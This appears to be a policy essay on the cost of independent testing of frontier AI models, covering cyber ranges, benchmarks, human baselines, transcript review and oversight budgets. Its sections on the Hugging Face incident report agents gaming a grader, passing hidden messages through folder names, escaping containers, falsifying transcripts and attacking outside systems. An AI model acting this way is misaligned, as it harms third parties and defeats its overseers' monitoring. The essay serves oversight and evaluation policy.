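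The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for corporate work, management and research, each with its own accounts. The model starts on a computer with network access but has no account on any of these systems. Its goal is to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password for the research system. AISI gave the models this goal but no help reaching it.

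| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier networks.

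Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- A setup error in a router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing ones.
- Automated software looked for malicious activity, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
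- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers had no security updates from September 2026 or later.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, so the results are hard to apply to a typical company. But according to Zorz, AISI thinks a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve on these results.

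Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reached a more reassuring conclusion about one of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two findings may be compatible, since Zero Energy had strong protections but nobody defending it. To find out, specialists would have to repair the router, turn the missing protections back on and add defenders, which would take very little computing.

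### How quickly a test stops being useful

Assuming that five to ten people worked full time on Zero Energy for five months, and that each cost AISI $250,000 a year including overheads, building the network would have cost $520,000 to $1.04 million. The 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 if the medians are close to the averages, so construction would have cost roughly 80 to 155 times as much as those runs.

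A high construction cost matters less if many models take the test before it becomes too easy:

- cost per useful result = construction cost ÷ number of models with informative results + cost of running one model

When a test costs $500,000 to build and $2,000 to run on each model, the cost per result depends almost entirely on how long the test stays in use.

| Models with informative results | Cost per result |
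|---|---|
| 3 | $169,000 |
| 10 | $52,000 |
| 50 | $12,000 |

AISI has published results for three models on Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reports. The earlier networks didn't last long either. Claude Mythos Preview first completed *The Last Ones*, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in April 2026. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts.

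Irregular's shorter tasks have the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of the network attack tasks and 85% of the tasks on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both, so neither set can measure further improvement. Only the tasks on evading detection still can, because the models scored 51% and 52% on them.

A test that the best model always passes can still be useful. GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast on Zero Energy as GPT-6 Astra and cost 2.6 times less, so time and cost can still distinguish models when success rates don't. The test can also show when other developers catch up, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions plans to test those developers' models. An overseer can also reuse most of the network in a harder version. If a revision took one month instead of five, it would cost about $100,000 to $210,000 on the assumptions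 above.

Building tests quickly is harder than paying for them. OpenAI released two versions of its Sol model seven weeks apart, while the Zero Energy test took about 22 weeks to build. An overseer that wanted a new test of this size every seven weeks would need about three teams working in parallel, and each team would have to guess what models will be able to do five months later.

Cheap runs can at least help debug expensive tests. Five months of work and an outside review had not prevented the router error, but a trial run with a strong model might have exposed it. The trial model has to be nearly as capable as the one the overseer wants to test, though, so the overseer may need early access to it.

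### The price of secret flaws

Hacking tests need software flaws that the model doesn't know about. EquiStamp, a company that evaluates models for others, was asked to build a harder version of a popular benchmark with serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy them on the exploit market, where one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

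At those prices, 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, or 0.5–1% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run. Just 50 tasks would still give an imprecise score, and the overseer couldn't use the flaws for long. A public body that knows about a serious flaw has a duty, or at least a strong reason, to tell the software's maker, and the flaw stops being secret once the maker fixes it.

Recently published flaws are a cheaper substitute. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older flaws may have been easier, or the model may have read about them in training. Either way, the original test could no longer measure improvement, and its replacement will probably need new flaws every few months too. The money then goes to employing people who can turn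 new flaws into working tasks, instead of to buying flaws.

One frontier developer suggested a third option to Canal, which was to let its model find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but probing real systems for weaknesses could harm the people who use them. The overseer would also have to check every flaw the model reported.

### Comparing models with people

A score on a new task is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on it. *TasteVal*, the test of research judgement, gives a rough idea of what it costs to find out. Each attempt by a human expert cost $9,123, of which at most $100 was for chips. If the expert worked eight hours a day for the full five days, the remaining cost comes to about $225 an hour, including the coding agent the expert used. At that rate, the 71 expert attempts behind RE-Bench would have cost up to $128,000, compared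 with at most $840 for the chips in one pass by a model.

Baselines get more expensive as tests get longer. The table assumes 50 tasks, three experts per task and $225 an hour.

| Length of each task | Hours of expert work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1,200 | $270,000 |
| 40 hours | 6,000 | $1.35 million |
| 160 hours | 24,000 | $5.4 million |

For comparison, ten attempts by a model at each of the 50 tasks would cost about $34,000, with 50 million tokens per attempt and the caching assumed earlier. The overseer pays for the baseline once and can reuse it for every model, but only while the tasks remain hard enough to be worth running. Asking experts to estimate how long a task would take them, as AISI did for *The Last Ones*, costs far less than paying them to do it. Such estimates are less reliable, particularly for work that nobody has done in that form.

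Some questions need people in the test itself. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. A standard formula gives the number of people such a trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

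- people per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between their rates. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without AI. A trial with about 76 people per group could then reliably detect an effect only if AI raised the success rate to at least about 28%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take about 204 people per group. Assuming each participant costs $10,000 in pay, supervision, laboratory space and materials, a trial with 153 people would cost about $1.5 million and one with 408 about $4.1 million.

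Time is a bigger problem than money here. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, better models were available. A larger trial would take even longer. An overseer could run cheaper written tests on every new model and save laboratory trials for the few that seem much more capable, but it would have to make some decisions before the trial had finished.

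### Checking the tests themselves

Long tasks also need detailed marking schemes. PaperBench grades its 20 replicated papers on 8,316 separate criteria, or about 416 per paper, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. If a person took two minutes to check each criterion, grading a paper would take 14 hours and cost about $3,100 at $225 an hour, compared with $66 for the small model that usually does the grading. Automated grading makes this kind of test affordable, although people still have to write the criteria and check that the grader applies them properly.

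Poorly built tests can give badly wrong results, and the scores alone don't reveal the faults. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard removed a scaffold in December 2025 after logs showed that test data had leaked to the agent. On two of the leaderboard's benchmarks, about 40% of runs were affected by faults in the test environment.

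Finding such faults requires reading transcripts. At ten minutes per transcript and $100 an hour, reading all 21,730 attempts in the leaderboard's original campaign would cost about $360,000, nine times the cost of running them. Reading a random 5% would cost about $18,000 and should be enough to find common faults, but it could easily miss a rare case of serious misbehaviour.

Faulty tasks can also make agents behave badly. In ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI was running before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents have to exploit a specified flaw in real software. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and their search led to the attack. Impossible tasks also make scores hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze. If it was tested on the full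 set and didn't cheat, it solved 61–71% of the possible tasks.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. The agents already knew how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they wrongly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked mainly to learn how the grading worked.

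Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research made up the investigating team. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth and published four weeks after they started. If all three worked full time for those four weeks at $225 an hour, their labour was worth about $108,000. They also used roughly $400,000 of AI analysis, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment.

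So the computing cost more than the staff, the reverse of Zero Energy, because there was so much text to read. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If they averaged 3 million tokens and a person can read 20,000 an hour, reading them all once would take 195,000 hours, or more than 100 years of full-time work. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

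A small budget for AI analysis, or slow access to it, would have limited the work. OpenAI let the team process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. On the same assumption about length, one pass through all the transcripts takes 98 minutes at the lower limit and 10 at the higher one. The team ran twelve passes, each for a different kind of behaviour. Outside testers rarely get access this fast, and Axios reports that they often share a single connection with strict usage limits.

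The team's conclusions changed as it received more data. It began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI later calculated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team already had some of these. It learned only during this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team would have missed this if it had stopped after the two days originally planned.

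Even so, the investigation covered only part of what an overseer would want to know. OpenAI set the dates and could redact confidential information. The scope excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and how training had produced the behaviour. Investigating causes could take weeks or months and would need deep access, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Three people working for three months would cost about $350,000 at the same hourly rate, excluding computing.

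METR also admits it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and suggested that the law should give investigators the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes in the United States. Such a law seems right for serious incidents. It would cost the overseer very little and would probably improve an investigation more than extra staff would.

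### Keeping agents contained

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a service that let them install software packages. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate environment, but they all shared one copy of this service. An agent with only the permissions needed to install a package could create a folder whose name contained a message, and the others could read it. Some agents also broke out of the software containers meant to confine them.

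Fixing this takes engineering work unrelated to measuring ability. For example, a tester could give every agent its own read-only copy of the packages, but would then have to look for every other service the agents share. METR found that the agents had also passed information through other parts of Artifactory and through outside websites.

AISI had its own incident during a hacking test. It had given agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and a few of them took action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. Several of its teams worked on this with help from the NCSC, and AISI resumed most testing at the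 end of September.

For an overseer, a pause like this may matter more than the engineers' time, because developers kept releasing models during it. Containment can also make a test less realistic, since an agent without internet access can't do everything an attacker's agent could. An overseer that wants both realism and safety has to build a convincing imitation of the internet, which makes every test more expensive to build.

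### Whether AI can do the checking

METR's investigation is also good evidence on how well AI can review other AI's work. The team had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, and in several cases someone later checked the results.

| Task for the reviewing agents | Result |
|---|---|
| Find which agent wrote each of 100 random messages, using the full data | Found the likely author of 99 |
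| Do the same for 15 messages about the attack, using the early data | Found 3, while a later search by OpenAI found 6 in the same transcripts |
| Find agents that considered alerting a human | Reported 10 cases, of which 3 to 6 were real |
| Find transcripts with falsified actions | Found 96 but missed several others |

The reviewers did best on questions with a definite, checkable answer, and after METR had improved the instructions. They did worse on tasks that needed judgement. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts was 20% or about 50%, depending on how strictly the reviewers applied the criteria. One reviewer left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

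Checking the automated reviewers was hard because they wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and often didn't highlight what mattered most. Automated review therefore still needs skilled people, perhaps more skilled than manual review requires, because they have to notice when a plausible summary is wrong. Open-ended audits are even harder, and in Anthropic's contest, described earlier, the AI auditor usually missed the planted motive even with the best tool.

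Another problem arises when the reviewer resembles the model under review. About 5% of the agents in the attack were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might even have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had approval from other agents on the message board, who were also taking part in the attack.

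METR saw no sign that its reviewers had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. An overseer could reduce this risk in a few ways:

- Use models from different developers. Repeating METR's analysis with a second model would cost about another $400,000 if its prices were similar.
- Hide known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts. If a reviewer finds 45 of 50, it probably catches about 90% of similar cases.
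- Compare what two reviewers find. If one finds a cases, the other finds b, and c are in both lists, the total is about a × b ÷ c.

If one reviewer finds 60 cases, another finds 50, and 40 of these are the same, the estimated total is 75. Together they have found 70, so about five remain. This works only if the reviewers miss cases independently. Models trained on similar data may overlook the same well-hidden behaviour, making the estimate too low. People should therefore read at least a random sample of the transcripts that no reviewer has flagged.

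AI can already do most of the reading and probably much of the programming that a test requires, but it can't yet replace the specialists who decide what to look for and whether to believe the results. As tests get longer, an overseer will still need these specialists, along with more AI analysis for each of them.

### Whether evaluators need to match developers' pay

AI developers want to hire the same people who can build a network like Zero Energy or train a very large model to reveal a hidden ability. Companies that take in millions of dollars a year per employee can pay a scarce specialist far more than a government normally would, and they can add shares, which an overseer can't offer and shouldn't allow its staff to hold.

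An overseer doesn't need as many researchers as a developer, which has hundreds or low thousands, because most of those researchers work on making models better. Three outsiders produced a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack, although they relied on nine OpenAI researchers to explain the data. It is harder to determine how much an overseer must pay the people it does need.

Suppose it employs 100 specialists, who cost $250,000 each at government rates and $1 million each at developers' rates. Both figures are assumptions, and the best-known researchers cost much more.

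| Pay policy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Government rates for all 100 | $25 million |
| Developers' rates for 20, government rates for 80 | $40 million |
| Developers' rates for all 100 | $100 million |

Fully matching developers' pay for a small staff would cost $75 million a year more than paying government rates. That is 15% of the cost of Grok 4's final training run, and less than 2% of the $4.1 billion Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025. Matching that computing would have cost the full $4.1 billion. So a large government can afford to match developers' pay for a small staff, but mostly can't afford to match their computing.

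An overseer may also not need to match developers' pay in full. Some people accept lower pay for public work, and an overseer can offer them access to models from every developer and a chance to influence how the world uses those models. It can also hire specialist firms for a single project, as AISI did with SpecterOps, or borrow staff from other public bodies such as the NCSC. I expect these options to cover much of the work, but they are weakest for skills people learn only at frontier developers, such as reinforcement learning on very large models. For jobs that need those skills, the overseer should be ready to pay what developers pay.

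Low pay can also weaken evaluators' independence, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason not to upset it. Outside testing organisations already face this pressure because they depend on voluntary access. Lawrence Chan told Axios that they have to stay on companies' good side. Higher pay, with a waiting period before staff can join a company they have tested, would reduce the pressure on individuals. Government pay rules may make higher pay difficult even where the money is available, so a law that creates an overseer should probably exempt a small number of technical posts from them.

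## What a year of independent testing would cost

An overseer can turn the prices in the earlier sections into a yearly budget once it decides how many models to test and how thoroughly:

- versions tested = developers × versions per developer each year
- yearly cost = versions tested × cost per version + staff + test building + secure computing + research

The examples below assume that six frontier developers each release five versions a year worth testing, or 30 in total. That may be low, given how quickly OpenAI has replaced versions of its Sol model. They also assume that technical staff cost $350,000 each, including overheads. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, used this figure in 2026 to estimate what the US government's testing centre needs.

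### Three programmes

A basic programme runs existing tests on all 30 versions, at a cost of about $100,000 per version. That covers Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index ($39,000 if a tenth of the input is uncached), eight runs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests ($36,000), AutoformBench ($14,000) and six runs of each TasteVal task ($13,500). Twenty technical staff run the tests and check the results.

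A deep programme runs the same tests on all 30 versions and examines 12 of them, two per developer, much more thoroughly.

| Part of the deep examination | Cost per version |
|---|---|
| The basic tests | $0.1 million |
| 500 agent tasks, ten attempts each at 50 million tokens, before and after fine-tuning | $0.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning in two dangerous fields | $1.3 million |
| Ten open-ended searches like the one that broke HAWK | $1 million |
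| 3,000 runs to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | $0.1 million |
| AI analysis of the transcripts | $0.4 million |
| Total | $3.6 million |

The price of reinforcement learning is based on a model that cost $500 million to pretrain, and on the developer doing the work on its own chips under supervision. The deep programme employs 100 technical staff and pays 20 of them $1 million each to match what developers pay. It also spends $12 million a year on three sets of expert baselines for 40-hour tasks, two laboratory trials with about 150 novices each, and 50 unpublished software flaws.

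A research programme adds independent interpretability and large experiments. It builds a $3.3 million set of interpretability tools for one of each developer's pretraining runs, and uses the tools to explain 100 long attempts by each of the 12 versions, at $10,000 per attempt. It also tests each developer's best model on AI research in 48 attempts, each of which can use experiments worth 0.1% of Grok 4's final run. The technical staff doubles to 200, with 40 of them paid at developers' rates.

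The research programme also needs somewhere safe to keep model weights. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that setting up an expanded US centre with a secure computing facility would cost $155 million to $275 million. The table spreads the midpoint of that range over five years.

| Yearly cost | Basic | Deep | Research |
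|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | $3 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| Technical staff | $7 million | $35 million | $70 million |
| Extra pay to match developers | – | $13 million | $26 million |
| Expert baselines, trials and software flaws | – | $12 million | $12 million |
| Interpretability | – | – | $32 million |
| Large research experiments | – | – | $144 million |
| Secure facility | – | – | $43 million |
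| Total | $10 million | $105 million | $372 million |
| Share of Grok 4's final run ($500 million) | 2% | 21% | 74% |
| Share of Anthropic's R&D compute in 2025 ($4.1 billion) | 0.2% | 2.6% | 9% |

These totals cover six developers, but the last two rows each compare them with a single developer. Per developer, the deep programme costs $17.5 million a year, or 3.5% of the cost of Grok 4's final run. If the largest final runs now cost $1.7 billion to $3 billion, as extrapolated earlier, the whole research programme costs 12–22% as much as one such run.

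### What would push the total up

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Added yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Test three unfinished versions of each of the 12 models, without fine-tuning | $16 million |
| Rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, at $168 a run | $59 million |
| Examine all 30 versions deeply | $63 million |
| Allow 1 billion tokens per attempt in the agent tests | $157 million |
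| Give each research attempt 1% of a final run instead of 0.1% | $1.3 billion |

Only the last change brings the budget close to a developer's. It would raise the cost of the research programme to about $1.7 billion, more than three times the cost of Grok 4's final run and about 40% of what Anthropic spent on research and development compute in 2025. So whether an overseer needs a developer's resources depends mainly on whether it must run large experiments itself. The evidence that it must is weak, since small experiments followed by a larger check of the agent's final choice may reveal most of the same skill.

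The budget will also grow if tests keep getting more expensive. The cost of running the best available model on standard benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year. At the lower rate, running the deep programme's tests would cost about $400 million in two years, even with no new tests. An overseer with a fixed budget would have to drop most of its tests.

### Budgets proposed for a US centre

Two American proposals would cost about as much as the deep programme, although they divide the money differently. IFP estimates the US centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration asks of it in the AI Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. FAS estimates $67 million to $155 million a year on top of the set-up cost, with 80 to 150 technical staff.

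IFP budgets 8% of the cost of staff and overheads for computing. That is about $5.7 million out of a total of $84 million, compared with $45 million for running tests in the deep programme. The $5.7 million would pay for one deep examination and the basic tests on about 20 other versions. IFP also assumes that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, freeing engineers for other work. Experience with Zero Energy suggests that tests need major updates sooner. IFP's figure is therefore probably too low for a centre that wants to find the limits of new models.

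The FAS memo adopts other researchers' estimate that a secure cluster of 128 to 512 leading chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 chips, and xAI's Colossus data centre has 200,000. A 512-chip cluster could run many behavioural tests and small fine-tuning jobs, but it would be too small for the research programme. At the speeds assumed earlier, building the six sets of interpretability tools would keep about 1,000 chips busy all year, and the large research experiments would need another 6,600. The large experiments could run on ordinary rented chips because they don't need access to the weights of the agent running them.

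### What evaluators have now

The UK's AISI is the best funded of the public testing bodies described here. Its parent department, DSIT, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). At the October 2026 exchange rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or three quarters of the cost of the deep programme. AISI also does research on safeguards, control and persuasion, so it can't spend all of this on testing.

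In October 2026, the UK government announced another £120 million for the institute in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. The announcement's entry for the institute doesn't say what period the money covers. If it were spread evenly over the three financial years to 2029/30, the institute would have £100 million a year ($134 million), enough for the deep programme. If it all came in one year, the institute would have £180 million ($242 million) that year and £60 million again afterwards.

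According to its website, the AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, substantial computing resources and priority access to leading models. The UK government has also promised it priority use of Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Renting that many chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $119 million, more than the institute's planned yearly budget, so the budget alone understates the institute's resources.

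The American centre is much smaller. Housed at NIST, the US standards agency, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026. That included $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for the centre, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for full funding. A loan from a government technology fund brings the centre's budget to about $15 million by IFP's count.

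That would pay for the basic programme, with little left for building new tests. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, but IFP notes that it prepared the request before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were released. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In November the centre still had $10 million a year and no permanent leader (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). IFP calculates that the centre would receive $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on testing as the UK does. That is more than twice the cost of the research programme, so a large government could afford it.

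The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some were lawyers, economists and policy specialists rather than technical staff. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological and hacking risks. The contracts run for three years, so this is about €3 million a year, roughly the cost of running the basic programme's tests. METR, which depends on donations, received $17 million as its share of a 2024 grant from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. That is about a sixth of what the deep programme costs in one year.

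### Time and access

Testers also need enough time with a model and a fast enough connection to it. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days with a new model before its release, down from weeks.

The usage limits on testers' shared connections can also rule out a test the overseer can afford. The 500-task agent set uses up to 250 billion tokens, and the table shows how long that takes at different speeds. Two of the speeds are the limits OpenAI gave the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and the slowest is an assumption.

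| Tokens per minute | Time for one pass through the agent tests |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 87 days |
| 40 million | 4.3 days |
| 400 million | 10 hours |

Some of the work also has to happen in order. Suppose a team takes two days to adapt its scaffold, 4.3 days to run the agent tests, a week to fine-tune the model, another 4.3 days to repeat the tests and five days to check the transcripts. That is more than three weeks, even if nothing goes wrong. Even a single TasteVal run can last up to five days, and the search that broke HAWK took 60 hours. An overseer with a week before release could run little more than the basic tests.

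Lawrence Chan told Axios that testers get short windows and limited access because testing is voluntary. A developer that doesn't have to admit testers can also decide when they come and what they may do. Extra funding might even make this worse, if developers became less willing to admit an evaluator with more staff and more ambitious tests. A legal right to test would help more than funding, provided it specified the time, the connection speed and the versions the developer has to supply.

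### What Europe's Code of Practice requires

The European Union has gone some way towards this. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Signing the code is voluntary. Its chapter on safety and security covers the resources that evaluation teams need:

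- Time: enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example that suits most risks and methods.
- Access: whatever the tests need, including, where appropriate, the model's activations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.
- Computing: enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.
- Engineering support: enough to find software faults and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.

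Twenty working days is four weeks, so the three-week schedule above would just fit. Under the code, developers should also use qualified independent evaluators alongside their own teams. A developer can go without them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

On paper this addresses most of the complaints testers made to Axios. But the code mostly relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the developer interprets first. The developer also picks the outside evaluators, who may want to be picked again. The AI Office could correct for this, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model, test it and appoint independent experts. To judge whether a developer's computing budget was adequate, though, the AI Office needs people who know what a thorough test involves, and perhaps its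 own test results for comparison.

The exception for failed searches could become important if demand for evaluators grows faster than supply. If six developers released major models at the same time and each wanted a team of ten, they would need 60 evaluators. An overseer that trains evaluators, or keeps a public list of qualified ones, would make the exception harder to use.

### Testing during training

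Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the most important moment to guard. In comments quoted by Axios, he says a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend, could do harm during training or while its developer tests it. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument because it happened during a test by the developer. A developer may also use a model for its own research long before customers get it.

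Testing unfinished versions is cheap compared with the rest of the deep programme. Running the basic tests and one pass of the large agent tests costs about $443,000 per version. Testing three unfinished versions of each of the 12 models would add $16 million a year, or 15% of the programme's cost. Testing is most useful during reinforcement learning, because a model that has only been pretrained is usually a poor agent. Starting early also eases the shortage of time, because the team can adapt its scaffolds and prepare fine-tuning data before the final version exists.

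Testing models before they are finished is difficult because developers keep them secret, for commercial reasons and to prevent theft. Early results can also go out of date within weeks if the developer adds a lot of training afterwards. An overseer would still have to test the final version, but it could concentrate on tasks where earlier versions had nearly succeeded. It could also require the developer to report any large jump in ability between tests, so that it didn't have to test on a fixed schedule.

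### The argument for matching developers

The case that overseers need resources close to a developer's can be put as follows:

1. Some dangerous abilities appear only with a very large computing budget, expert elicitation or large experiments.
2. A developer can afford to look for these in every model it makes, and so could a hostile state that stole the weights.
3. An overseer with a small fraction of those resources can look in only a few places.
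4. So it will miss dangers that a developer or a hostile state could find.
5. So it needs resources close to the developer's.

The first three steps have good evidence, including AISI's hacking tests with larger budgets and the search that broke HAWK. The fourth is probably also true, at least for some dangers.

The fifth step doesn't follow, because developers spend most of their computing on improving models. A developer with $4.1 billion of research compute may spend only a small part of it looking for dangers, so an overseer with $105 million could search some areas more thoroughly than the developer does. The overseer can also order the developer to investigate further when a cheap test gives worrying results. It has to pay for everything itself only if it can't trust or compel the developer to do any of the work.

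Even full parity would leave some dangers undetected, because no testing budget discussed here would pay for as many attempts as a widely used agent makes in a day. An overseer needs reports from real use to catch failures that occur once in a million tasks, and the power to demand changes after release.

Overseers do seem to need one kind of parity with developers, which is access to models about as capable as those they examine, preferably from more than one developer. They need to use AI to read long transcripts, as METR's team did at OpenAI. If a developer's unreleased models are much better than anything an overseer can use, the overseer will be checking the strongest systems with weaker ones.

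People commonly propose three ways for an overseer to manage with fewer resources than a developer has: developers could pay for the testing, evaluators could work inside the companies, and evaluators could share their results.

### Letting developers pay

Developers already support public bodies in kind. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, will receive up to £200 million of non-cash support from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI will contribute £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support.

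If the whole £200 million were model credits at retail prices, supplying them would cost the companies perhaps £31 million to £100 million, using the markups of 2 to 6.5 times assumed earlier. Giving credits would therefore cost a developer less than giving the same amount in cash. Credits would also be useful to a tester, since running tests accounts for $45 million of the deep programme's $105 million, but the overseer would still have to find the other $60 million for staff, baselines, trials and software flaws.

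Credits weaken independence in several ways. A developer can decline to renew them after a critical report. They work only on that developer's models, so the evaluator finds it easiest to test the developer that gives the most credits. The developer may also be able to see the test questions and could train on them. The biosecurity lab has a different job from AISI, but the same government now benefits from two companies whose models AISI tests, and it may be reluctant to offend them.

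A compulsory fee would avoid most of these problems. If the six developers split the cost of the deep programme equally, each would pay $17.5 million a year, about 0.04% of Anthropic's compute expense at its third-quarter rate. Charging by compute spending would be fairer to smaller developers. The money should go into a common fund, with the rate set in law, so that no company can reduce the budget by complaining about a result. Developers might accept this more readily than expected, since ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

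A fee doesn't give an overseer access to weights, unfinished models or internal records. Without that access, an overseer with a large budget could test released products thoroughly and still know little about the models that developers use only internally.

### Placing evaluators inside developers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers. Placing ten evaluators at each of six developers would cost $21 million a year, at $350,000 per evaluator. They could examine models during training, use the developer's fast connections, and supervise fine-tuning without moving the weights.

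Leaving the weights where they are and placing evaluators inside the developers would save most of the $43 million a year that the research programme allows for its facility. FAS wants a facility that is disconnected from the internet and can withstand attacks by hostile states. It cites researchers who think that no existing data centre or AI company meets this standard. Copying six developers' weights to a less secure building would create a new target for thieves, and FAS argues that the centre couldn't safely host them without a secure enough facility. Evaluators inside the developers would add much less to the risk of theft, although each one is another person with access.

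But embedded evaluators rely on the company's own records. METR's investigation showed that those records can be incomplete or wrong even if the developer doesn't intend to mislead anyone. Evaluators who work there for years may also come to share the staff's assumptions, or hope for a job at the company.

An overseer could reduce these risks by employing the evaluators itself, moving them to a different developer each year and letting them publish without the company's approval, except where publication would reveal a security flaw or a trade secret. The evaluators would need the right to search the developer's systems directly instead of asking for documents. A small outside team should also repeat some of their tests on the released model. If the two teams' scores differed widely, they could look for differences in the model, its safeguards or the test.

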